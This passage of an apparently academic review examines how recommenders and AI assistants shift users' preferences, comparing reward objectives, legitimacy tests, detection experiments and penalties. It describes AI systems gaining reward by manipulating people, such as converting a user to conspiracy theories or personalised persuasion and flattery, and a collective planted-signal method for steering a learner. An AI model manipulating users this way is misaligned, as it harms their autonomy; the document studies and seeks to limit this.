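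Real-time reward fails in Bob's case because converting him earns more reward from the third step. Final reward fails even over a single step, where a system that converts Bob earns 100 points from the conspiracy theorist he has become, while one that leaves him alone earns 10. This total leaves out the natural Bob's first reaction. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it, so their judgment already reflects the effect of any flattery or concealment in it.

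Myopic reward removes the gain from long campaigns of persuasion, but it still favours clickbait, because the reader's later disillusionment doesn't count.

All three objectives let the system influence the person who judges it. An engineer might therefore choose a judge the system can't change, for example, the person as she was at the start.

### Derek the poet

That choice fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

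Suppose the assistant works with Derek for ten steps and needs the first one to get him writing. The ambitious Derek gives 0 points to a step without poetry and 10 to a step as a poet. Once he is a poet, he gives each such step −10. (The −10 comes from the paper, and the other numbers are invented.)

| Objective | Leave Derek alone | Make him a poet and keep him one |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 0 | 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 |
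| Real-time reward | 0 | 0 + 9 × (−10) = −90 |

Under initial reward, the best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him however much he objects. The assistant serves his old ambition for the rest of his time with it, even though it has made him lose that ambition, because he could only achieve it by becoming someone who didn't want it. The assistant would behave the same way even if he scored each step as a poet at −1,000. It would have left Derek alone under real-time reward and the natural Bob alone under initial reward, so each objective works in the case where the other fails.

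Optimizing for initial reward can also stop a person from changing at all. In the kitchen game, a player who likes delivering soup might pick up an onion while crossing the room. Handling onions would make her like handling them, and she would then deliver less soup. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore blocks her from putting the onion in the pot, even when the onion would improve the game score. A therapy chatbot could do something similar to a man who initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If its reward model reflects what he approved of on the first day, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will give much the same answers when the engineers ask again.

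Natural-shift reward would help the man in therapy, because it counts the doubts he would have developed on his own. It doesn't help Derek, because without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious man who wrote no poems. His natural preferences are therefore his initial ones, and the assistant again makes him a poet. The objective also doesn't reward improvements a person would never have made alone, though many people want such improvements from a teacher or a therapist.

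Privileged reward requires somebody to decide which version of the person is right. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person into that state and ask what they want. If the engineers instead chose a version they could observe, such as the ambitious Derek, they would still have to explain why that version is the right one.

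### Why caution often means doing nothing

Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that changes how a person's preferences evolve. Since a preference state includes beliefs and moods, a strict reading would forbid almost any worthwhile conversation. The constraint also leaves Diana on the couch, even if she would thank the trainer an hour later. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues work through, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

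The last objective, which they call ParetoUD, allows influence on the condition that

EU_u(π) ≥ EU_u(π_noop) for every reachable u,

where EU_u(π) is the total score that the person in state u would expect to give to policy π. This can work. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore recommends that the system persuade Taylor, though it doesn't say which career to choose, so the system may still decide who Taylor becomes.

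Doing nothing always meets the condition, because it is no worse than itself. Any other policy needs the consent of every version of the person, so the natural Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory and the tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Adding more possible versions of a person can rule out more policies but can never make a rejected policy acceptable.

ParetoUD gives some vetoes to versions of a person who don't exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system could also send Bob a good newspaper. The natural Bob would give it 20 points, better than the 10 he gives to inaction. The conspiracy theorist would give it −200, worse than his −100 for inaction. ParetoUD then forbids the newspaper because the conspiracy theorist objects, even though only the system could turn Bob into him.

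Inaction may not be neutral. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a music service has to put something on its home page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction because a site ranked by readers' votes would show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They suspect that no objective is right for every case of changing preferences, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends through change without a theory of how to do it. They add that if no available action is acceptable to every version of a person, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

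### Could the person have stopped it?

The eight objectives compare outcomes. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann looks at how a change came about. She considers a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person couldn't direct and correct the process, or if something significantly impeded their ability to do so. This test can distinguish Diana from Bob, although their scores are the same. Diana can direct and correct the process if she hired the trainer and can switch it off, but Bob can't if he doesn't know that a system is choosing what he reads.

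Ammann judges recommenders harshly, arguing that when a company has enough power over a population to change what its members value, they play no meaningful part in the change. The order of the items and the pull of certain kinds of content also make the change harder for them to correct. She expects AI assistants to cause similar changes without any malice. For example, an assistant that has to guess what someone wants for dinner could guess correctly more often by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

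A researcher who commented on the essay disputed part of this, arguing that most recommenders optimize only one step ahead, so they aren't rewarded for making people predictable later, and that clickbait can make people harder to predict. Ammann replied that the pressure comes from prediction combined with the commercial setting in which companies use it. The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Even a company that wanted only to help its users would have to specify which changes were legitimate, and if it got this wrong, training could reward the illegitimate ones. A defender of the test could reply that it at least requires the company to know less than the alternatives do. The company only has to know whether listeners could see what was happening and reverse it, not whether jazz is better than pop.

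The most serious difficulty is that a change can remove a person's wish to correct it without removing their ability to do so. In June the jazz listener has all the controls she had in January, but she doesn't use them because she now likes jazz. The same could be true of the conspiracy theorist. The natural reply is to apply the test during the change as well as afterwards, by checking whether the listener could have stopped it while she still might have wanted to. That works well for a sudden change, but if her taste moved a little each week, there may never have been a week in which she both noticed the change and objected to it.

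### Governing the path

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and that people form them partly by interacting with the world. Designers should therefore try to govern the path that a person's preferences take, instead of asking which point on it to serve. An AI system would try to improve people's well-being as best it could estimate it, within five constraints:

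- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set someone's urges against their deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of the path when looking back from its end.
- **Bounded influence:** there should be limits on how far and how fast it moves them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't add to the factual errors behind their preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

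Bounded influence has the most definite formula. With π₀ as a baseline policy, it requires

Σₜ d(E[uₜ under π], E[uₜ under π₀]) ≤ B,

where d measures the distance between two preference states, E is an average over the ways things might go, and B is a budget. A second limit caps the distance at any one time. Suppose the listener's liking for jazz would have stayed at 0.4, but the service raises it to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 over three months. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the service has used 0.6 of its budget.

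Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. If the listener would have stayed at 0.5, and the service is equally likely to move her to 0.9 or to 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the full range of possible paths.

That flaw looks fixable. A deeper objection is that the framework leaves the original question to whoever sets the baseline, the budget and the other limits. Reflective endorsement even repeats the mistake of final reward, because the converted Bob would approve of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran could answer that the constraints have to work together. Epistemic integrity would stop a system from giving Bob false theories, but it wouldn't stop a trainer from telling Diana truthfully that a walk might help. Kanwal and Tran also say that their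 five constraints aren't the only correct ones, and that they want designers to state such choices where others can examine them. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for a tutoring system, and they concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing path includes addiction or discrimination.

They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. Their own framework is more permissive, but only because someone has decided in advance which changes are acceptable.

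### If no version of a person is untouched

Some of the evidence that Kanwal and Tran collect supports the more radical view that all preferences form under influence and no earlier self has special authority. After a difficult choice, people often value the option they chose more highly than before, and the one they rejected less. They favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Even asking people what they want can affect their answers, and this could be true of asking them about kidney patients 60 times in a session. Feminist and critical race scholars have argued that unequal power shapes what people want from work, whom they care for and how readily they obey, so their existing preferences can't be taken at face value.

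On this view, the January listener is no more authentic than the June one, because radio stations, friends and perhaps an older brother's record collection had shaped her taste before she joined the service. The view also makes serving people's current preferences a less modest aim than it sounds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system helps to form preferences, satisfying the ones people reveal shapes people instead of serving them.

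Anyone who holds that every self is a product of influence needs a test of good influence, and Ammann's is one candidate. Without a test, the conspiracy theorist would seem as genuine as the man he replaced, and a company could defend any manipulation by pointing out that parents and advertisers influence people too. But someone can deny that the earlier Bob is automatically right and still object to deceiving him, because influences differ in whether they rely on true information, whether the person can argue back, and who profits. An estimate of how Bob would have developed without the system is still useful because it shows how much the system changed him, but it doesn't settle which Bob to serve.

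### A jazz fan who is glad of it

Suppose the listener reads on her profile page that she is becoming a jazz fan. She has never thought of herself that way, but she likes the idea. She goes to concerts, makes friends there, and a year later says she is glad the service told her.

Carroll and colleagues describe two proposals that differ on whether her gladness is enough. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. The label meets that standard because she is glad of the change. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could also produce the favourable judgement, so he asks that people approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions by an AI system. Under this stricter test, the listener must also have approved in January, before her tastes changed. She probably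 would have if she had no strong feelings about jazz and was open to new music. If she had said that she never wanted to become one of those jazz people, her later pleasure wouldn't be enough.

On Ammann's test, it matters that she could see and correct the label. The same love of jazz would be more suspect if it had come from a hidden score and a home page that changed without her knowledge. Her being glad afterwards would be weak evidence that she had any say in the change.

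The constraints proposed by Kanwal and Tran raise a different problem. The label may have been false when she read it, because the service was guessing from one week of listening. If it told her as a fact that she was a jazz fan, it gave her a mistaken belief about herself, and epistemic integrity rules that out even if she later became one. The service could have accurately told her that she had played a little more jazz than other music that week, and this might have led her to the same concerts.

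This matters more when the label is about something more serious than taste in music. Some people diagnosed with multiple personality also felt that the label made sense of their lives, but if the memories they recovered in therapy were false, being grateful for the diagnosis didn't make it a good one.

Those who think every preference is influenced would not treat either the listener's January preferences or her June preferences as decisive. They would ask what the service gained from the label and whether she could have learned about other music just as easily.

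None of these positions requires the service to stop playing jazz for her. She enjoys it now, and withholding it to restore her January tastes would be another attempt to change her without her agreement. What to play in June is a separate question from whether the service was entitled to change her taste, and from whether its training should reward it for doing so. A company could serve her present taste without counting her present approval as evidence that the earlier recommendations were good. Ordinary engagement data don't separate the two, because they record only that she pressed play.

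## How could such a change be detected and limited?

A music service could not tell from its logs whether its label had changed the jazz listener, though it would probably look there first. The logs hold the early plays, predictions and later plays of millions of people. They would show that listeners whom the software rated as likely jazz fans went on to play a lot of jazz, whether the software had guessed well or the service had made the guesses come true by acting on them.

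### One prediction for each kind of listener

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, trace the difficulty to the way software makes predictions. It usually applies a fixed rule to a person's recorded features, so two people with the same features get the same prediction. Those features may also affect the outcome directly. In symbols,

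Ŷ = f(X) and Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise,

where X stands for the features, f for the deployed model, Ŷ for its prediction and Y for what the person goes on to do. The company needs to know g, which gives the outcome that a different prediction would have produced for the same person. But its logs contain only one prediction for each value of X.

Suppose a service predicts that each listener's share of jazz in June will equal her share in her first week, and every prediction comes true. At least three formulas fit the logs perfectly. They would give different results only under a new model, such as one that predicted 0.2 for a listener whose first-week share was 0.6.

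| What determines the June share | Formula | Forecast under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the taste she arrived with | x | 0.6 |
| Her taste and the prediction equally | 0.5x + 0.5ŷ | 0.4 |
| Only the prediction | ŷ | 0.2 |

Data from more listeners wouldn't help, because each new row would fit all three formulas. Including the prediction as an extra variable can make things worse. In one simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a statistical model fitted this way attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. It then did worse under a new system than a model that ignored predictions.

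Frequent retraining can hide a model's effect on what it predicts. For squared error, a model that ignores this effect makes an extra error of α²d² when the deployed system changes, where α is the strength of the effect and d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. In the middle row of the table, α is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 0.4, so the extra error is 0.04. If each retrained version differs only slightly from the one before, the extra error stays tiny and gives engineers little warning of the effect.

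### Three ways to recover the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that recorded data can reveal the effect of predictions under any one of three conditions.

The most direct way to detect such a change is to add random noise to each prediction before the service acts on it. Listeners with the same features then get different predictions, and the company can compare what they do next. For the comparison to apply to a new system, the old one must have had some chance of making each prediction the new one would make for the same kind of person. A small amount of noise was enough in the simulations. But the noise deliberately gives some people worse predictions. This matters little for a home page but a great deal for a loan, where random predictions could mean random interest rates.

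A company can also detect the effect of its predictions by using a model that is more complicated than the behaviour it predicts. Suppose that people's later jazz listening would naturally rise in a straight line with their first-week listening, but the software's predictions curve upward for the heaviest jazz players. If later listening curves in the same way, the curve must have come from the predictions, provided that the natural relationship is a straight line and the effect of the prediction simply adds to it. The company can't confirm either assumption from the logs alone.

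The third condition is that predictions are discrete, as labels are. If the service calls anyone who scores above 0.5 a jazz fan, a listener at 0.51 gets the jazz page and an almost identical listener at 0.49 does not. A jump in later listening at the cut-off is then good evidence that the label caused it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It is most reliable for people near the cut-off. To apply the result to a listener who scores 0.9, the company has to assume that the label affects her as it affects them.

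All three methods need a record of what the system predicted for each person at the time. Researchers can't estimate a prediction's effect from the features and outcomes alone, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that public datasets rarely include predictions.

Their tests used real census records, but they invented the effect of the predictions. The theory also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, and that predictions change outcomes without changing features. The second assumption fits a single round of recommendations better than a long series, because a listener's features are mostly her past plays, and after a few months the service's earlier predictions will have influenced many of those.

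### A holdout for the jazz listener

A company can create the randomness it needs by withholding a treatment from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout. Technology companies have long been able to do this. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) describes a commercial search engine that shuffled its top four results for a small share of live traffic during one week in 2010. The engine recorded each order and people's clicks in nearly 400,000 search sessions.

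A holdout for the jazz label could work like this:

1. When the software first labels new listeners as jazz fans, the company saves each label, score and date. It then divides the listeners at random into two groups.
2. One group gets the usual page full of jazz. The other gets a page that the service builds without using the label. The company tells neither group about the label.
3. For six months the service keeps the groups' data apart, so that the plays of one group don't affect the recommendations of the other.
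4. Everyone then gets the same neutral page for a month.
5. Some months later the company offers everyone a free album from an alphabetical list, and plays them short samples of unfamiliar music without naming the genre.

The fourth step matters most. If the groups differ only while their pages differ, people were probably clicking on whatever they were shown. If the difference continues when everyone has the same page, something about the listeners has changed. They could have formed a habit or learned which musicians to search for, and the unnamed samples would help to distinguish these from a change in what they enjoy.

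Detecting a small change requires many listeners. Suppose jazz's share of each person's plays has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across listeners. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups, the company would need about 1,600 people in each. A streaming service could find that many in a day, but a university laboratory would struggle to.

The holdout would estimate the average effect of the label, but wouldn't show whether the label had changed any particular listener. It also wouldn't show how people's tastes would have developed without a music service, since both groups use one. If the neutral page bored people and they left, comparing only those who stayed would be misleading, so the company would have to follow up everyone it had assigned to either group. To learn whether seeing the label matters, the company would need two more groups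 who can see it, one with the jazz page and one without.

Giving each person both treatments in turn would require fewer people. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) used this design to test a browser's page of suggested websites. A Firefox extension switched each participant among four versions of the page, and the recommendations strongly reduced exploratory browsing. The design works well for habits that stop when the page changes, but poorly for acquired tastes. A listener who came to love jazz in the first month would still love it in the second, so the comparison would not detect the effect.

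### Measuring a service's power over its users

A holdout tests one change that a service could make. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure that covers every change open to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The sum runs over each person u in a population U. F is the set of actions the company could take, z(u) is a person's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would have been under action f. "Dist" measures the distance between the two, E averages over chance, and "sup" picks the action with the largest effect. If an action would raise one listener's jazz share by 0.2, lower another's by 0.1 and leave a third's unchanged, the average distance is 0.1, so performative power is at least 0.1.

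Experimenters can't try every action, but they don't need to, because each action they test gives a lower bound on the effect of the most powerful one. Experiments also tend to underestimate the tested action's effect. When group averages are compared, one listener's gain of 0.2 and the other's loss of 0.1 partly cancel out, whereas the definition counts both changes in full.

Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of learning about them. In their theoretical market, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two companies that offer perfect substitutes may have none. A listener who can easily take her playlists to another service is harder to steer.

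In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power in web search. They started from a European Commission case against Google, which had given its own shopping service a prominent place and moved competitors down. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the page appeared. They personally recruited 85 volunteers, who used it for up to five months. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

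When the extension swapped the top two results, the share of clicks going to Google's first choice fell from 43 to 24 per cent, a 44 per cent loss of traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its traffic by more than half. The largest loss, 66 per cent, came from moving it down one place on a page that also had advertisements and shopping boxes. That figure comes only from searches where Google would have shown a shopping box anyway, which made up 3.2 per cent of the total.

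Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tested were close to performatively stable. An engineer who saw only the clicks from one order could easily conclude that the order was right. Google's own ranking contained real information, since its first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there, but much of the apparent agreement between the ranking and its users came from the ranking itself.

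These results show what people did, not what they wanted. Someone who clicks on a different shop because it has moved to the top may want the same shoes as before. The experiment also relied on the assumption that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what a person does in later ones. That is reasonable for clicks, but a preference shift lasts, so a study of preferences couldn't rely on it.

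### Simulating a recommender before anyone uses it

A holdout measures a recommender's effect on people by exposing them to it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating the effect beforehand. Their method learns from old data how people's preferences change, then simulates people using the new system.

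In their model, a user's preferences at time t, uₜ, give a value to every item. They are part of a larger hidden state, zₜ, which also contains anything else that affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects the service to offer. (u is narrower than the preference state in Bob's example, because beliefs and moods are in z but not in u.) At each step the recommender offers a list, the user picks an item, and her hidden state changes depending on the list. The company sees the lists and her choices, but not her preferences.

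To infer preferences from choices, the researchers assume that the chance a user picks an item is proportional to how common such items are in the list, multiplied by e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the user and β controls how consistently she picks what she values. If a listener picks jazz from a list of nine jazz albums and one pop album, that is only weak evidence that she likes jazz, because someone with no preference would do the same nine times in ten. The rule therefore helps separate what people want from what the service showed them, which can't be done from raw clicks alone.

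A neural network then learns to estimate each user's next preferences from her history. Nobody knows her true preferences, so the researchers train it on whether its estimates, combined with the rule, predict her next choice. To test a new recommender, they run the following steps:

1. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her real history.
2. The new recommender, running in the simulation, offers her a list.
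3. The choice rule gives the chance of each pick, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the list and the pick to her history, and the network estimates her next preferences.
5. After many repetitions, the program averages the results over many simulated futures and many users.

The company would then have to judge whether the predicted changes were acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, instead of trying to define good changes. They treat any large departure from these shifts as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences, u₀. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural preference shift.

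They measure the departure by asking how much less the user would have valued the same items if her preferences had followed the safe course. If she now gives her jazz albums 9 points in total, but with her initial preferences would have given them 2, the distance is 7. The penalty enters training through an objective with three parts:

value to her current self + ν₁ × value to her initial self + ν₂ × value to her self under random recommendations.

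The weights ν₁ and ν₂ say how much the other two versions count. In the experiments all three counted equally.

### What the penalty achieved

The researchers simulated every user, because testing the method required knowing people's true preferences. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that would be easy to satisfy, given what they expected to see. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences.

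The next table gives the average total value of the items users picked. "Long-term" recommenders planned ahead, while "one-step" recommenders considered only the next choice.

| Who judges the items | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty | One-step, no penalty | One-step, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current self | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 6.20 |
| Her initial self | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 | 3.61 |
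| Her self under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 | 3.10 |
| Total (before rounding) | 6.33 | 16.05 | 9.69 | 12.90 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender pleased people most at the time, but they would have found the same items worthless under their initial preferences. It had drawn nearly everyone toward one set of preferences. The one-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree, even though it didn't plan ahead. With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept people's preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

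The researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise the total, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked but does not show that users were better off. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28.

Those figures come from recommenders trained on the true simulated users, but a real company would have only the neural network's imitation of its users. When the recommenders were trained on the imitation, the penalty still worked, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. However, the imitation put the total for the harmful recommender, the one without the penalty, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. Its estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but missed much of the harm, so a company that approved any recommender above a fixed score could have approved the harmful one.

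The penalty removes the problem of long horizons in Bob's case. Converting him earns 100H − 200 points from his current self over H steps, but his initial self and his natural self would each score it at −100H, so the total is negative at every horizon. Diana has the same scores, however, so the penalty also leaves her on the couch. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise harmless or welcome changes.

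The method also depends on the choice rule. In one test the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate rule, and it estimated preferences almost as well as a method that had an exact model of how they changed. Real people may depart from the rule in other ways. If listeners tap whatever is nearest and the rule ignores position, the network will treat choices caused by the page layout as evidence of musical taste. Its predictions also become less reliable when a new recommender shows people things that no earlier one did, so the historical data need to come from varied systems.

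### Is a random recommender the same as no recommender?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who knew all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use random recommendations as an approximation. Random recommendations remove the recommender's influence over which items a person sees, and a company could test them in a real experiment. They are probably the most practical baseline proposed for a streaming service.

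A random recommender also shapes taste. If 60 per cent of the catalogue the company chose is pop, a random page is mostly pop, and a listener whose taste drifts toward what she hears will drift toward pop. In the simulation, random recommendations also moved people's preferences, but in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

Without the service, the jazz listener wouldn't be hearing songs at random either. She would be listening to the radio, to her friends' suggestions and to records she already owned. A random page might also annoy her enough to make her leave, or teach her to ignore recommendations and search for herself. The comparison with random recommendations therefore estimates the effect of personalisation. It says little about how she would have changed without the service, which was the meaning of natural evolution in Bob's case. (Even a perfect estimate of natural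 evolution would leave open whether it is the right standard.)

### Why not just ask people?

A survey would be cheaper than a holdout or a simulator, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that people's opinions of an assistant are a poor guide to its influence on them.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss their rankings with an AI, and then rank the companies again. The AI argued for an order that the researchers had assigned regardless of the participant's views. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values, without changing the evidence or the recommended order.

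With this personalisation, 59.2 per cent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent without it, and their rankings also moved further toward the AI's order. But the researchers found no significant effect on seven measures of how people rated the AI, including trust, likeability, the quality of its answers and whether they would use it again. A company that monitored only those ratings would have missed the change in people's decisions.

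One question did detect the influence. People who got the personalised arguments said the AI had influenced them more (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), so surveys can help if they ask about influence directly. But knowing about the influence didn't cancel it. People who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest toward it, even though they judged the AI's advice less correct.

The stock experiment comes closer to testing classification than the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, because its AI used a profile of each person. In the trial, an assistant's memory of earlier chats made little difference. The profiles in the stock experiment affected what people chose but may not have changed what they wanted. Participants ranked the shares without buying any, and personalisation had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest.

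Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would help. Their 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw no warning, and others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

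The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return, with effects between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible. The estimated effect of the warning about agreement on people's certainty was a reduction of 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03.

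Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. A company or regulator that judged warnings by whether people became more sceptical would conclude that they worked, even though the warnings didn't reduce the feeling of being understood.

### Acting less on the prediction

A company could keep classifying people but weaken the loop at its first link by letting the predictions affect them less. In the earlier example, the share of listeners who liked jazz was 0.3 + 0.5θ, and retraining settled at 0.6. If promoting jazz half as strongly halved the effect on listeners, the share would be 0.3 + 0.25θ, and retraining would settle at 0.4.

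The drawback is a less personal service. Someone who has loved jazz for thirty years would have to look harder for it, and the company would probably lose some of her listening time. Mixing in random items has a similar drawback, but the company would also learn something from the randomness.

Researchers have tested parts of this approach on people. Adomavicius and colleagues found that a simple yes or no influenced people's own ratings less than a precise predicted rating did. In the search experiment, people chose an item much less often when it was moved down the page. These experiments measured ratings and clicks, and a weaker effect on those doesn't guarantee a smaller change in taste over a year.

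### Removing the reward for influence

Shorter horizons and swapping learners between environments can hide a system's incentive to change people, but they have the drawbacks described earlier. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method, which lets a system plan ahead but gives it no credit for gains that come from changing people.

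They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The method divides the effects of an action into causal paths, and removes those that run through the delicate part. To score an action a, it calculates

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the reward that a would earn if the delicate state Z developed as it would have under a default action ā.

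Suppose a listener clicks five times a day on a mixed home page (the numbers here are invented). On a page full of jazz, she would eventually click seven times a day, but only because she comes to like jazz. With the taste she would have had under the mixed page, she would click on the jazz page four times. A system with an ordinary long-term objective picks the jazz page because seven clicks is more than five. Under the path-specific objective, the jazz page counts for only four clicks, so the system picks the mixed page.

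This removes the reward for changing the person but leaves all four of the loop's links intact, and she may still change as a side effect of something else the system does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, meaning that the delicate state rarely comes to harm unless something is trying to influence it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. Musical taste may be less so, if people come to like whatever they often hear.

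The method also needs information that experiments generally can't provide. An experimenter can play someone jazz for a year, but can't observe how she would have responded to that year with the taste she would have had without it. Beyond a single time step, engineers would have to rely on a causal model of how people change, perhaps a learned simulator like the one by Carroll and colleagues. They would also have to choose the default action and accept that the system gets no credit for welcome changes. The tests used simulated news readers designed by Krueger and colleagues, so they don't show how the method would affect real people.

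### Letting listeners correct the label

On a profile page like Spotify's, the jazz listener could correct a wrong label before the service does much with it, which would break the first link. She could also tell the company something her clicks don't show, such as that she plays jazz only while cooking. This would cost the company little, but listeners would have to do the checking.

A correction page works best for people who recognise a wrong label. But some employees in Shang and colleagues' study seemed to defer to an AI's ratings of them, and Petro describes people who looked for evidence to justify a wrong inference. The page could therefore cut the first link for some listeners but strengthen the second for others.

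Rahman and colleagues recommend showing people how an AI uses their personal information and letting them control it, but their experiment didn't test those controls. A streaming service could test a page where listeners correct the labels it has given them by opening the page to a random half of its listeners. It would need to compare what the two halves played and liked months later, because the number of corrections wouldn't show how many people had come to believe a wrong label.

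### Listeners who train their recommender

People can also intervene at the third link by changing the feedback they give. The participants in Cen and colleagues' study did this when they learned which signals a music player used. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when changing feedback is worth the effort.

In Shirali's model, a rational part of the user decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive part decides how long she stays. The algorithm chooses items to maximize the time she stays. Suppose a listener at work gets 10 points of benefit from calm music and 8 from a favourite singer who distracts her, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. The algorithm will then offer the singer. To change what it offers, she has to refuse music she would have enjoyed and wait for her refusals to take effect.

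When other users' behaviour keeps the tempting item as the default, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Her own horizon, in steps, must be longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the benefit of the better item and r(a) that of the tempting one. Here the threshold is 10/2, or five steps. If the singer were worth 9 points, it would be ten. The closer the two items are in value, the more patience she needs, and a less patient listener ends up serving the algorithm's goal.

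A button that registers disinterest lets her make her wishes clear without giving up as much music, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it loses her 1 point, the threshold in the example falls from 5 steps to 3.5 under Shirali's formula. The nuisance is useful because a signal is more convincing when not everybody would bother to send it.

These results are purely mathematical and assume that the algorithm accurately models its users' strategies, that users know what benefits them, and that their interests stay fixed during a session. The last assumption limits how much this kind of steering can protect against a preference shift, because a listener who has come to want jazz will steer the algorithm toward more of it.

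Groups can steer a system more easily than individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about people who agree to plant the same unusual signal in their data. If a share α of users take part, and the signal occurs naturally with probability ξ, the system learns to respond to it as they want with a success rate of at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

Suppose 1 per cent of listeners agree to play an obscure recording of birdsong and then only folk music, and the birdsong would otherwise appear in one listening history in 100,000. The guaranteed success rate is 1 − 0.00001 × 99, or about 99.9 per cent, so almost anyone who later plays the birdsong will get folk music. The calculation assumes the company learns the best possible predictor from all the data it collects. A company that noticed the birdsong could remove those histories before retraining.
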